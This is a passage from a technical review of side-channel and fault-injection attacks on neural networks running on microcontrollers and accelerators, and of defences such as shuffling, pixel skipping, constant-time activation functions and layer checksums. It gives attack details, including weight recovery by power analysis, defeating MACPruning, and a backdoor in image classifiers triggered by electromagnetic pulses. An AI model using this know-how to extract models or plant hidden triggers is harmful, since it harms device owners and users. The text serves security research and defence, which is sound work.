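with i running from 1 to 2n − 1. If the groups don't differ, about half of the lowest i readings come from each, and every term stays small.

For example, the readings 1, 2, 8, 9 and the readings 3, 4, 6, 7 both average 5, so the standard t-test gives a score of 0. The Anderson-Darling score is 1.09, compared with 0.42 if readings from the two groups alternated perfectly. Four readings per group are far too few to prove a difference, but the score grows with the number of traces if the difference is real. An Anderson-Darling score above 11.18 indicates leakage, with the same false-alarm rate as the t-test's usual limit of 4.5.

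Mikulec and colleagues applied both tests to the repaired shuffle on a Cortex-M4. They measured one neuron with 784 inputs and changed only the first input. The Anderson-Darling score stayed above its limit from about 20,000 traces per group onward, while the standard score was still close to its limit at 25,000. In one setting, only the Anderson-Darling test detected leakage, at three moments.

Three moments is few out of the 108,300 analysed in each trace, and at seven false alarms in a million, chance alone would produce 0.7 on average. The researchers therefore also tried an attack using the two moments with the strongest peaks. With up to 50,000 traces, it recovered the exponent of one weight, which shows only that the weight's size is between 1/16 and 1/8. The same attack failed at the moments the standard test had flagged. The attacker also had to know beforehand that the weight was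 between −0.5 and 0.5, a range with only 14 possible exponents at the precision used. The attack could therefore have succeeded by luck, and recovering more weights would be much stronger evidence that it works.

One of the two moments came at the very end of the computation, when the neuron's sum is almost complete and includes the target product whatever the order. If the leak comes from that sum, shuffling can't remove it, and a developer would have to protect the sum another way, such as by masking it.

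### Accelerators that do many multiplications at once

Shuffling matters less on an accelerator with many MAC units. In January 2026, *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* examined a circuit in which every unit multiplies the same input by a different weight. An attacker who measures the chip's total power sees the combined power consumption of all the units.

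Collecting more traces doesn't help much here. The other units process the same input as the target, so their power consumption also varies with that input and doesn't average out as ordinary noise would. With enough units, some wrong weights match the total power consumption better than the correct one. This happened at about 15 units in noiseless simulations and at about eight on an FPGA with 100,000 traces.

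The researchers conclude that shuffling suits accelerators with fewer than 15 parallel units. Above that number, an attack on total power should fail even without shuffling, though shuffling would still help against an electromagnetic probe that picks up only a few units. However, they didn't measure a shuffled accelerator, and their attacker guesses about one unit at a time. An attacker who models several units together might succeed even above 15 units. Parallel circuits also have less to shuffle, because shuffling can't reorder neurons that run at the same time.

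### Shuffling inside the processor

In *ShuffleV*, Narkthong, Luo and Xu (2025) built the shuffling into a RISC-V processor, so it works with any program without changes to the code. The processor keeps the next few instructions in a buffer, four in the version they tested most, and picks one at random to execute. It can only choose instructions that don't need a result from another instruction still in the buffer. To increase the number it can choose from, the processor has spare registers and assigns a new one to each result, so unrelated calculations don't have to wait for each other just because the program stores their results in the same register.

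ShuffleV increased running time by 9% to 13% on six full-size image networks. Most of the slowdown comes from branches, because the processor must wait for each branch and then refill the buffer. The energy for one inference of a small test network rose 14%, from 3.24 to 3.69 millijoules.

On an FPGA, the test system used 23% more lookup tables and 17% more flip-flops. The processor makes up only about half of that system, so its own lookup-table count probably grew by around 60%. In a microcontroller with more memory and peripherals, the percentage increase for the whole chip would be smaller.

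Narkthong and colleagues attacked a program containing five MACs. They compared ShuffleV with Ibex, the open-source processor it extends, and with Ibex's own protection, which inserts dummy instructions at random.

| Processor | Extra time | Result of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ibex | none | all five weights with 150 to 670 traces |
| Ibex with dummy instructions | 37.5% | all five weights with 10,000 to 37,000 traces |
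| ShuffleV | 13.7% | first four weights narrowed to five candidates each with 45,000 to 130,000 traces; fifth not recovered with a million |
| ShuffleV with dummy instructions | 41.8% | no weights recovered with a million traces |

The ShuffleV paper claims that the defence protects all weights from the fifth onwards, but the program has only five, so the claim depends on just one. It is plausible because random shifts build up as a program runs, and the first four weights are used soon after the signal that starts the recording. However, ShuffleV moved a neural network's multiplications by at most about 19 cycles, whereas shuffling a neuron's multiplications can put each one in any of 784 positions. ShuffleV also can't reorder the additions to a running sum, because each addition needs the previous result.

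### Skipping unimportant pixels

Random skipping is possible because neural networks can often recognise an image with some of its pixels missing. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) leaves out a random selection of pixels in each inference, along with all the multiplications that use them. It protects only the first layer, because an attacker needs that layer's outputs to attack the second.

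Dropping pixels at random costs accuracy, so the method first works out which ones matter. It places an extra layer in front of the trained network, with one adjustable number per pixel, and trains those numbers to keep the classification accurate while using only a set share of the pixels. The pixels with the highest scores count as important. During inference, the program goes through the pixels one by one:

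1. If the pixel is important, multiply it by its weight and add the product to the sum.
2. If it is unimportant, look at a random bit. If the bit is 1, multiply and add as usual.
3. If the bit is 0, go to the next pixel.

In the main setting, 40% of the pixels are important and the chip processes half of the others, so it uses 70% of the image on average.

The claimed gain grows exponentially along the neuron. Suppose that all pixels are unimportant and the chip processes each one with probability 1/2. To attack the fifth weight, the attacker has to predict the running sum, which depends on which of the first four products it includes. There are 2⁴ = 16 possibilities, and the chip uses the fifth pixel only half the time, so a given prediction fits one trace in 32. By the same square rule as for shuffling, the attack needs 32² = 1,024 times as many traces. For any probability p, the factor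 for weight number j is

R = 1 / (p² × max(p, 1 − p)^(2(j − 1)))

With p = 0.5, this is 4ʲ. With p = 0.9, it first reaches 1,000, the level that Ding and colleagues treat as safe, at the 33rd weight.

Ding and colleagues checked the formula on a Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz by measuring how far the electromagnetic signal of each weight weakened. The average of 20 measurements, each with 100,000 traces, fitted the formula well. But nearly all of the gain depends on the attacker not knowing which pixels the chip skipped. If only the timing were uncertain, recovering the 20th weight at p = 0.5 would take about 130 times as many traces, rather than the trillion times as many that the formula gives. They also considered an attacker who combines several skipping patterns, but only in theory.

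### The price of skipping

The table shows the results for small colour pictures in the main setting. The accuracy loss is relative to the original accuracy.

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy loss | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.15% | 1.72% | 0.61% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.06% | 2.74% | 0.58% |
| GoogleNet | 92.84% | 2.87% | 2.23% |

If the chip ignores importance when dropping pixels, the extra time falls to 0.26–1.01%, but the accuracy loss rises to 3.48–5.71%. Even the smallest accuracy loss in the table is noticeable, with MobileNetV2's mistakes rising from about 6.9 to 8.5 per 100 pictures.

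The extra time is small because the first layer accounts for only a small part of the computation in these large networks. Ding and colleagues count 6 cycles for an unprotected MAC in the first layer, while the checks and random choices raise the average to 17.5 cycles per pixel, including skipped pixels. In a small fully connected network, the first layer often accounts for most of the computation. The network that Mikulec and colleagues used, with 784 inputs and layers of 300, 100 and 10 neurons, has 88% of its MACs in the first layer. It would take about 2.7 times as long to run with MACPruning, if MACs in the other layers also take 6 cycles.

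Ding and colleagues compare their method's overhead with 18% for shuffling and 127% for masking. The masking figure matches the cycle counts of MaskedNet, an FPGA circuit, so it isn't the overhead of masking on a microcontroller. Masking multiplied the cycle count of Athanasiou and colleagues' software by 5.6 on a Cortex-M4. The 18% for shuffling is higher than the 4% to 10% overhead of the repaired routine.

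### Reading the skips from the trace

In January 2026, Casalino and colleagues showed in *Double Strike* that an attacker can tell from the trace which pixels the chip skips. The processor runs a different sequence of instructions for important pixels, unimportant pixels that it uses and unimportant pixels that it skips. The three sequences differ in length and power consumption, so an attacker can tell them apart. The attacker then knows when each multiplication took place and which products the running sum contains, which removes both uncertainties.

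Ding and colleagues hadn't published their code, so the researchers wrote their own version from the description and ran it on a Cortex-M4 at 7.37 MHz. The first layer of their network had five neurons with 32 inputs each. They attacked seven weights per neuron, 35 in total, of which 25 were important. Without MACPruning, CPA recovered 34 of the 35 weights with 50,000 traces.

MACPruning worked against ordinary analysis, which ignores the skipping pattern and recovered only 3 of the 25 important weights. All three were in the first neuron, where the chip had made only one random choice before reaching them. The attack probably failed on later neurons because skips in earlier ones made their start times vary.

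When the researchers first sorted the same traces by skipping pattern, they recovered 24 of the 25 weights. The missing weight was the one CPA had also failed to recover without MACPruning, so the defence had lost practically all its effect. They also unexpectedly recovered all ten unimportant weights. On this chip, a weight still affects power consumption during the next MAC, and an important pixel came after each of the ten.

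The network in this test was small, the important pixels were chosen at random rather than through training, and the attacker already knew all the earlier weights when attacking each new one. These conditions might change the number of traces, but the three cases would still differ from one another in a larger network.

### Would removing the branches help?

Casalino and colleagues argue that removing the branches that make the three cases look different wouldn't be enough to hide the important pixels. To show why, they describe a version without branches that, for each pixel, calculates the address of one of two functions and calls it. One function multiplies and adds, and the other returns the sum unchanged. Important and unimportant pixels now look the same when the chip uses them, but a skip still looks different. Over many runs, the attacker can therefore identify the important pixels,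 which the chip never skips.

The researchers didn't run this version, but simple arithmetic supports their claim. If the chip skips an unimportant pixel half the time, the chance that it never skips that pixel in 30 runs is about one in a billion. In an image with 784 pixels, the chance that any unimportant pixel is mistaken for an important one is less than one in a million. An attacker who sometimes misreads a skip would need more runs, but attacks on weights already use thousands of traces.

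Casalino and colleagues are probably right that the problem is the skipping and not the branches, although their argument is not a complete proof, because the two functions do different work. A program could do the same work for every pixel and add the unwanted products to a second sum that it never uses, so that a skip would look much like any other MAC. But this program would save no time, and each multiplication would again happen at a fixed moment on every run, where an attacker could measure it. An attacker who chooses the inputs could also set the other pixels to zero, as Maji and colleagues did on unprotected chips, so that skipping them makes no difference to the sum.

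Shuffling was easier to repair because the chip does the same multiplications in every run, and they look alike. The order leaked from a separate routine that runs before the inference, so Puškáč and colleagues could replace that routine without changing the basic method. They suggest combining shuffling with masking, as Dubey and colleagues did earlier in hardware, or with random delays, which other researchers have tried around activation functions.

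## Activation functions that always take the same time

Shuffling changes when each multiplication happens, but every neuron still ends with an activation function, which Batina and colleagues could identify from its running time alone. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, measured the same timing leak on a newer chip and then removed it.

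The tests ran on an 84 MHz Cortex-M4 with floating-point hardware, using inputs from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.01. ReLU took about 12 cycles, sigmoid about 221, and tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, about 403. ReLU's time barely changed with the input, while the other two varied, most visibly near the middle of the range. An attacker needs to know a layer's activation function before moving on to the next layer.

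### Random delays average out

*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) tries to hide the timing differences between activation functions by adding a random delay to each. On a Cortex-M4 running at 7 MHz with compiler optimisation off, ReLU took 0.02 milliseconds on average, sigmoid 0.45 and tanh 0.52. With the delays, all three took about 3 to 10 milliseconds, and their plots looked alike.

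The averages still differed, at 6.31 milliseconds for ReLU, 6.72 for sigmoid and 6.81 for tanh. Sigmoid was 0.41 milliseconds slower than ReLU, compared with 0.43 before. The delay adds the same amount to every function on average, so an attacker who averages enough measurements recovers the original differences. The researchers' leakage test couldn't show this because it compared 5,000 inferences on a fixed input with 5,000 on random inputs, always with the same function.

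Tyvodar and colleagues built a similar defence on their own chip and attacked it. They first timed each delayed function 10,000 times and calculated the mean μ and variance σ² of its running time. They then timed an unknown function repeatedly and gave each candidate a score:

score = −Σ (ln σ² + (t − μ)² / σ²)

where t is one measured time and the sum runs over all the measurements. The highest score marks the function most likely to have produced those times. The means were 9.96 microseconds for ReLU, 12.38 for sigmoid and 14.52 for tanh, with variances between 20.3 and 20.6. A single measurement of 12 microseconds gives scores of −3.22, −3.03 and −3.34, which slightly favours sigmoid. These small differences add up, and after about 2,000 measurements the correct function had clearly pulled ahead in all three cases.

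An attacker could probably succeed with fewer measurements. With a standard deviation of about 4.5 microseconds, the average of 100 measurements is typically off by 0.45 microseconds, while the two closest means are 2.1 microseconds apart. A layer with 512 neurons runs its activation function 512 times per inference, so one inference might be enough for an attacker who can time each run separately. Longer delays improve protection only slowly, because the delays must be spread ten times as widely to make an attacker need a hundred times as many measurements.

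The delays are also expensive on small networks. Breier and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2.8% to 11%, but for a neuron with 4,096 inputs in VGG-19, an image network whose output layer alone has about four million weights. From their timings, a neuron with 784 inputs needs about 18 milliseconds for its multiplications and additions, so a delay of 6.3 milliseconds adds 35%. With seven inputs, the delay would last about 40 times as long as the arithmetic. (The paper gives the mean delay as 0.6 milliseconds, a tenth of what its measurements imply.)

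### One fraction for four functions

Tyvodar and colleagues instead rewrote the functions so that every input goes through the same instructions. Library versions of sigmoid and tanh calculate exponentials, which take a varying number of cycles. The new versions use a Padé approximation, a fraction of two polynomials that closely follows a function near zero. For tanh it is

R(x) = x × (1 + 5x²/39 + 2x⁴/715 + x⁶/135135) / (1 + 6x²/13 + 10x⁴/429 + 4x⁶/19305)

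This takes one division and a fixed number of additions and multiplications. At x = 1 it gives 0.761594, which matches tanh to six decimal places.

The same fraction serves three other functions. Sigmoid is ½ + ½ tanh(x/2). Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, is x times the sigmoid of x. GELU, another smooth relative, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and a common approximation expresses that probability through tanh:

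GELU(x) ≈ x/2 × (1 + tanh(√(2/π) × (x + 0.044715x³)))

The fraction is inaccurate far from zero. At x = 100 it gives about 3.67, although tanh never exceeds 1. The program therefore returns 1 for inputs above 4.97 and −1 for inputs below −4.97. The researchers chose this threshold so that the fraction's error there equals the error from rounding tanh up to 1. The fraction itself reaches 1 at that point, so the output doesn't jump. The sigmoid's threshold is twice as large, at 9.94, because its formula halves x. The researchers chose the other thresholds by experiment, 3.6 for GELU and 8 for Swish. Above those values the program returns x, and below their negatives it returns 0.

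### Choosing a result without a branch

An ordinary threshold test would bring back a branch and its timing leak. The new code instead always calculates both candidate results and selects one with a word of all 1s or all 0s, as in the constant-time ReLU by Maji and colleagues. It ANDs one candidate with that word and the other with the word's bitwise inverse, then ORs the two results. For x = 6, the word is all 1s, so the bits of the number 1 pass through unchanged and every bit of the fraction's result becomes 0. Programmers call such a word a bit mask, but this isn't the masking described in earlier sections, which uses random shares.

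ReLU needs none of this arithmetic. To make it take as long as the others, the researchers had it calculate the tanh fraction and discard the result, then added a few empty instructions to match the cycle count exactly. They preferred real arithmetic because a long run of empty instructions would look different from a normal computation in other side channels.

The researchers wrote everything in C++ and, as a last step, checked in the compiled code that the four smooth functions had no branches at three optimisation levels. The running time varied when they used C++'s ordinary conditional expression for the thresholds instead of the bitwise selection.

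### Cycle counts and errors

Each rewritten function took the same number of cycles for every input tested. The first version covers three functions and takes 88 cycles. The second covers all five, takes 108 cycles, and was tested on integers from −500 to 500.

| Function | First test: before, after | Second test: average before, after | Largest reported error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 12, 88 | 9, 108 | none |
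| Sigmoid | 221, 88 | 161, 108 | 0.00005 |
| Tanh | 403, 88 | 157, 108 | 0.0001 |
| GELU | not tested | 103, 108 | 0.0004 |
| Swish | not tested | 174, 108 | 0.0011 |

The two tests give inconsistent timings for the unprotected code. The slowest tanh in the second test took about 225 cycles, far below the 403 in the first, although the second test's inputs included every whole number from −8 to 8. The unprotected code was probably built differently for the two tests, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain, but the protected sigmoid and tanh were faster in both.

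The second test also missed the worst errors, because it used only whole numbers. Swish's largest reported error is at x = 9, but the error just above the threshold of 8 is about 0.0027, because the program returns x where the true value is x times 0.99966. For GELU, the error just above 3.6 is about 0.0006. An 8-bit number that covers the range from 0 to 8 has steps of about 0.03, more than ten times the larger of these errors. The researchers didn't run a complete network, so the effect on accuracy remains untested, but it seems unlikely to be large.

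### The cost for a whole network

In 2018, Batina and colleagues expected functions such as sigmoid and tanh to be difficult to write in constant time and warned of "substantial performance degradation". The 2024 survey repeated the warning and cited a twofold slowdown, but that slowdown came from multiplication. The new measurements contradict both warnings for sigmoid and tanh. However, the time saved comes from replacing the library's exponentials with a faster approximation. A developer could also use that approximation without constant-time code, but nobody has measured how much faster this unprotected version would be.

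ReLU becomes 76 cycles slower in the three-function version. A network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs needs 406,528 MACs. The slower ReLU adds 512 × 76 = 38,912 cycles, or just under half a millisecond at 84 MHz. Even if each MAC took only one cycle, this would add less than 10% to the MAC time. At six cycles per MAC, the figure Ding and colleagues used for a Cortex-M4, it adds 1.6%.

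The overhead is proportionally larger where each activation follows only a few MACs. In the 67-weight network that Fillo and colleagues attacked, 12 ReLUs would add 912 cycles, more than twice the 402 cycles for the MACs at six cycles each. A convolutional layer with nine MACs per output would take more than twice as long as it does without the protection.

Developers can avoid this overhead in many networks because plain ReLU already ran in constant time on this chip. The compiler had turned it into a conditional move, which takes the same time whether or not it replaces the value with zero. The padding therefore only hides that the function is ReLU, which helps little if an attacker can try the few common functions, starting with ReLU as the most likely.

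A plain ReLU does not always run in constant time. On the Cortex-M4 used by Breier and colleagues, it took about two cycles longer for positive inputs than for negative ones, which is enough for the sign-change attack by Maji and colleagues. A developer has to check the compiled code for ReLU or time it on the target chip.

### When the compiler puts the branch back

Compilers can undo the protection in this kind of code. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor types with many versions of two common compilers, GCC and LLVM. They ran the results in an emulator with different secret keys and looked for changes in the path through the code or in the memory addresses it used. Of 5,716 compiled programs, 7.5% had a branch that depended on the secret and 6.4% had a memory access that did.

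One case came from HACL*, a library whose source code is formally proven to have no such leaks. It chose between two values with a word of all 1s or all 0s, as the activation functions do. Some versions of LLVM detected that this arithmetic was a choice between two values. They replaced it with a branch on RISC-V, and with a load from an address that depended on the secret on 32-bit Arm. The load may not affect timing on a microcontroller without a data cache, but the branch could.

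Schneider and colleagues found fewer such cases with GCC, the compiler Tyvodar and colleagues used. But a result showing no leak holds only for the exact program tested. Moving the selection into its own function created a leak in one library that had compiled safely. Tyvodar and colleagues warn that link-time optimisation, which reworks the whole program at once, may also create leaks in their functions. Their timing test is easy to repeat because it uses a cycle counter built into the chip.

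A more lasting solution would be a way to tell the compiler not to change the selection. The security company Trail of Bits (2025) describes a built-in function for this in *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code*. LLVM's developers were still reviewing the function in May 2026, according to a message in the thread *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (Arsenault, 2026).

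Constant timing also doesn't prevent leakage through power consumption. The word that selects the result can leak, as it did in the constant-time ReLU by Maji and colleagues. They also used CPA on their constant-time multiplication to recover a weight's sign from the top byte of the product and the weight's size from the bottom byte. Tyvodar and colleagues describe their functions as one building block to combine with other protections.

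### Other steps whose time varies

Several other steps of inference leak information through timing, and some are easy to fix. Many programs divide each pixel by 255 before the first layer. On a chip without a hardware divider, the software subtracts the divisor only when the next bit of the result is 1, so each 1 takes extra time. Maji and colleagues reconstructed test images exactly from this step on an ATmega328P. A developer can remove the division by scaling the first layer's weights to accept raw pixels, which adds no computation during inference.

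Converting a whole number to floating point can also leak information through timing. The ATmega328P's routine divides the number by 128 and then doubles it until it reaches at least 1. An input of 200 needs no doublings, while an input of 5 needs five, so an attacker can estimate the input's size from the conversion time. The conversion leaked almost nothing on a Cortex-M0+. Maji and colleagues avoid floating point by storing all of a layer's weights relative to their largest exponent. For example, weights of 1.75, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 1 × 2⁻² become 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25 in fixed point. Each weight then takes three bytes instead of four.

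In networks with one-bit weights, a weight of −1 makes the program negate the input before adding it, which takes extra cycles. An attacker can read all the weights from these timing differences. Max pooling can leak in a similar way. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) traces differences in running time to PyTorch's pooling code, which updates the maximum only when it finds a larger value. Those measurements aren't from a microcontroller, but a pooling loop with the same branch could leak on one too. The bitwise selection used for the activation functions would remove the branch.

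Skipped zeros are harder to deal with. Some programs save energy by skipping every multiplication by zero, and Maji and colleagues used the resulting gaps to recover the outlines of handwritten digits on a black background. *FeatureBleed* (2026) demonstrates the same problem in large accelerators, using an Intel server processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. The only complete fix is to do the multiplications anyway. If four-fifths of the inputs are zero, the first layer needs five times as many MACs, a far larger overhead than any of the rewritten activation functions would add to a network of that size.

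## Faults during inference on a Cortex-M4 and the cost of checking in software

Masking and constant-time code hide what a chip computes, but they don't stop an attacker from changing the computation. A fault attack also needs no statistics, since one well-timed pulse can change an output. Huckelberry and colleagues rate fault attacks as a medium risk for TinyML devices, at 5.7 out of 10, and describe comprehensive defences as difficult and expensive. They consider skipped instructions the most interesting type of fault, because an attacker can use them to extract keys or gain privileges as well as to change a network's output.

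### What one skipped instruction can do

In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) were the first to skip single instructions in a complete network on a 32-bit microcontroller. They aimed laser and electromagnetic pulses at a Cortex-M4 running a network that sorts small greyscale pictures of clothes into ten categories. The network has two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 70,914 weights and biases in 8-bit format. Without faults, it classified 77 of the 100 test pictures correctly.

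The first attack targeted the loop that applies the first layer's 32 filters to the picture. If the chip skips the jump back to the start of the loop, the remaining filters never run. Ending the loop at the 17th filter hardly changed the accuracy, but ending it at the first filters made the network repeat its answer for the previous picture, because that picture's results were still in SRAM. With ten categories, the repeated answer is right about one time in ten. An attacker could use this to open a face-recognition lock by injecting the fault during their own scan, just after an authorised person's.

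The second target was the bias of a single neuron in the first fully connected layer. The table shows the network's accuracy after a fault in one of the first four neurons.

| Faulted neuron | Simulated | Laser | Electromagnetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Second | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Third | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| Fourth | 28% | 28% | 35% |

With a wrong bias in the first neuron, the network classified about half of the pictures as "T-shirt", so an attacker can steer the output towards a category by choosing which neuron to target. Faults in the ReLU did less damage. When the chip skipped the step that sets negative values to zero, accuracy fell to 74% with the laser and 61% with electromagnetic pulses. In a simulation of CMSIS-NN, Arm's library of fast neural-network routines, skipping one instruction caused the worst result, with 98 of 100 pictures classified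 as "T-shirt".

The laser attack required an opened chip and a bench costing about €100,000. The electromagnetic bench cost about €30,000 and did not require opening the chip. Both attacks relied on a signal that the researchers had added to the program to mark when to inject the fault. A real attacker would have to find that moment from the chip's emissions, which Gaine and colleagues consider feasible because the program's loops leave a recognisable pattern. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really* reports that many injection devices cost less than a thousand dollars.

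Two of these attacks can be countered with little extra computation. If the program clears the SRAM between inferences, the network can't repeat its previous answer. The first layer's results take up about 25 KB, so clearing them takes about 6,300 four-byte writes, compared with about three million MACs for one inference. The program can counter the bias attack by limiting each neuron's output to a normal range. In simulation, limits of −2,048 and 2,048 restored the original accuracy for all four neurons in the table.

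### The same pulse on different number formats

Faults can also corrupt the weights, and the damage depends on how the program stores them. In 32-bit floating point, the number 0.5 has the exponent bits 01111110, and flipping the first of these bits turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit format that covers the range from −1 to 1, 0.5 is stored as 64, or 01000000 in binary, and flipping the first bit turns it into −0.5. This error is also large, but the floating-point error can overwhelm every other number in the network.

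Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, tested four formats with real electromagnetic pulses from a generator mounted on a converted 3D printer. The target was a separate 4 MB SRAM chip. The researchers loaded part of a network's weights into it, fired one pulse, read the weights back and ran the damaged network on a graphics card. They repeated this for 352 parts of four large networks that classify images into 1,000 categories.

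Each pulse changed between 6% and 8% of the bits on average, whatever the format. Networks with 32-bit floating-point weights always fell to about 0.1% accuracy, the level of random guessing, and those with 16-bit floating-point weights nearly always did. With 8-bit integers, the result depended on which part of the network the pulse hit.

| Network, 8-bit weights | No fault | First part hit | Middle part hit | Last part hit |
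| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| VGG-11 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |

Breier and colleagues conclude that 8-bit integers offer the best balance of accuracy and resistance to faults. That seems right for single flipped bits, but the high figures in the table would probably not carry over to a microcontroller. VGG-11 survived a hit in the middle because one of its layers is 98 MB, so the pulse changed only about 0.6% of that layer's weights. A network on a microcontroller has to fit into 1 or 2 MB. A pulse that damages a 4 MB chip this widely would hit all of the network's layers at once, including the first, where faults made even 8-bit networks fail completely.

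Formats that share an exponent between several numbers bring back part of the floating-point problem. *Microscaling* formats save space by storing one 8-bit exponent for every 32 numbers, and *Security Analysis of Microscaling Formats Under Fault Injection* reports that one fault in that exponent corrupts all 32.

### A fault as a secret trigger

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who, unlike those described so far, has also tampered with the network before it reached the device, for instance as a supplier of trained models. The attacker trains the network to give a chosen answer whenever one particular internal value is unusually high. That value never gets so high in normal use, so the network works normally until the attacker raises the value with a fault.

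The researchers planted this backdoor in 8-bit networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour pictures. In one version, for 10% of the training examples, they set one value in a convolutional layer's output to 127, the maximum, and labelled those examples as category 7. In another, they edited the trained weights, which required no training data. The altered digit networks still recognised 97% to 99% of normal digits.

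They then triggered the backdoor on two Cortex-M4 boards. Between 6% and 34% of the electromagnetic pulses had the intended effect, depending on the target. Voltage glitches on a board made for such experiments succeeded 32% of the time against the input and nearly always against the convolutional layers. After a successful fault, the network always gave the attacker's answer. Only 13% of pulses worked against a single multiplication instruction, but the attacker still typically needed just six tries. The same fault did not change the answer of a network without the backdoor, because one wrong byte rarely affects the result.

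Ordinary backdoor detectors look for suspicious inputs, but this attack uses genuine ones. Four detectors found a pixel-triggered backdoor in the digit network, but only one found the backdoor in that network's second convolutional layer. None found the backdoor in the second layer of the colour-picture network. The attack requires a lot of access, because the attacker has to alter the network beforehand, practise on an identical board and get close to the victim's device. The researchers also added a timing signal to the program, as in the 2023 experiments.

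A detector that examines the network in advance may miss this backdoor, but a program that checks its own arithmetic during inference could catch the fault that triggers it.

### Running everything two or three times

The simplest form of redundancy is to run everything twice. A third run also lets the program correct an error by taking the majority result. Müller-Gritschneder (2025), in *Low Overhead Fault Tolerance for tinyML and Security Applications*, puts the usual cost at more than twice the original for duplication and more than three times for triplication.

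The comparisons account for part of the excess. A program that duplicates every instruction also needs twice as many registers, so it may have to move values to memory and back. A program could instead repeat the entire inference and compare only the final answers, which should take almost exactly twice as long. But if a fault has changed a stored weight, both runs use the wrong weight and produce the same wrong answer, so the comparison doesn't detect the fault.

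Most of the long loops in neural network inference only multiply and add, and a program can check thousands of these operations with a single comparison. Gaine and colleagues expected duplication and other local checks to have "prohibitive additional costs" for neural networks because inference consists of so many long loops, which is a reasonable objection to checking each step.

### One checksum for a whole layer

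A fully connected layer computes y = Wx, where x holds n inputs, y holds m sums and W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Each sum is

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

Adding up all m sums and grouping the terms by input gives

y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

where cⱼ is the sum of the weights in column j. The column sums don't depend on the input, so the developer can calculate them once and store them with the weights. During inference, the program multiplies them by the inputs and compares the result with the total of the outputs.

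Suppose a layer has the weights 2, −1, 3 in its first row and 4, 1, −2 in its second, and the inputs are 5, 2 and 1. The outputs are 11 and 20, which add up to 31. The column sums are 6, 0 and 1, and 6 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 is also 31. If a fault flips one bit of the first output and turns 11 into 3, the total drops to 23 and the check fails.

A layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs needs 784 × 512 = 401,408 MACs. The checksum adds 784 MACs, or 1/512 (about 0.2%), plus about 512 additions and one comparison. The 784 column sums take up about 3 KB at four bytes each, compared with 401 KB for the 8-bit weights. The MAC overhead is higher for layers with few outputs, reaching 10% for an output layer with ten neurons.

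The checksum also detects a changed weight, unless that weight's input is zero, in which case the change does no harm. This is an advantage over running the layer twice.

### What the checksum misses

Errors that cancel leave the total unchanged. If one fault turns 11 into 12 and another turns 20 into 19, the outputs still add up to 31. Random errors rarely cancel, and an attacker would need two precisely controlled faults to make it happen.

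The check also misses a fault that changes the input before the layer starts, because both sides of the comparison then use the same wrong value and still agree. Hommes and colleagues triggered one of their backdoors this way, by changing a pixel while the program was copying the picture. The check can miss even a fault that affects only the main calculation. If the fault changes the second input in the example from 2 to 7, the outputs become 6 and 25, which still add up to 31 because the second column's weights add up to zero.

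Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues close this last gap by giving the rows different multipliers (*Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*, 2023). Counting the second row twice changes the column sums to 10, 1 and −1. The expected total is now 51, but the wrong outputs give 6 + 2 × 25 = 56.

The checksum doesn't cover activation functions. The sum of a ReLU's outputs can't be predicted from the sum of its inputs, since ReLU(5) + ReLU(−5) is 5 but ReLU(5 − 5) is 0. The program therefore has to compare the totals before it applies the activation function, and the check misses any later error.

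Finally, a fault can disrupt the comparison itself. If the fault makes the chip skip the jump to the alarm, the program continues as if the check had passed. Skipping the jump doesn't change the answer, so the attacker needs one fault to change the answer and another to suppress the alarm.

### Overheads against random errors

Sharif and colleagues built a complete protection scheme around such checksums, designed for random errors such as bits flipped by radiation in a drone's processor. They left out a second check found in an older version of the checksum because, for a fully connected layer, it amounts to repeating the whole multiplication. Convolutional layers use a similar checksum based on the sum of all filters. After each layer's main calculation, the program runs the remaining steps twice, including adding the bias, converting back to 8 bits and applying the activation function.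 It also reads each stored result back and sets a flag to show that the layer finished.

They tested four standard TinyML networks in a simulator of a RISC-V processor. For each version of each network, they ran 200,000 inferences and flipped one random bit in a processor register during each. The baseline in the table combines earlier checksums with duplicated instructions. The last column counts errors that changed the network's output without raising an alarm, with an adjustment for the longer running time.

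| Network | Wrong outputs, unprotected | Extra time, baseline | Extra time, new checks | Undetected wrong outputs, new checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly detection | 35.5% | 135.8% | 10.5% | 0.19% |
| Keyword spotting | 17.5% | 45.1% | 23.5% | 0.03% |
| Visual wake-up | 13.7% | 48.9% | 24.6% | 0.18% |
| Image classification | 27.8% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 0.07% |

The anomaly detector benefits most because it consists mainly of fully connected layers. Its running time is 1.1 times the original, down from 2.4 times. The new checks miss about as few errors as the baseline and add less than 5% to memory use.

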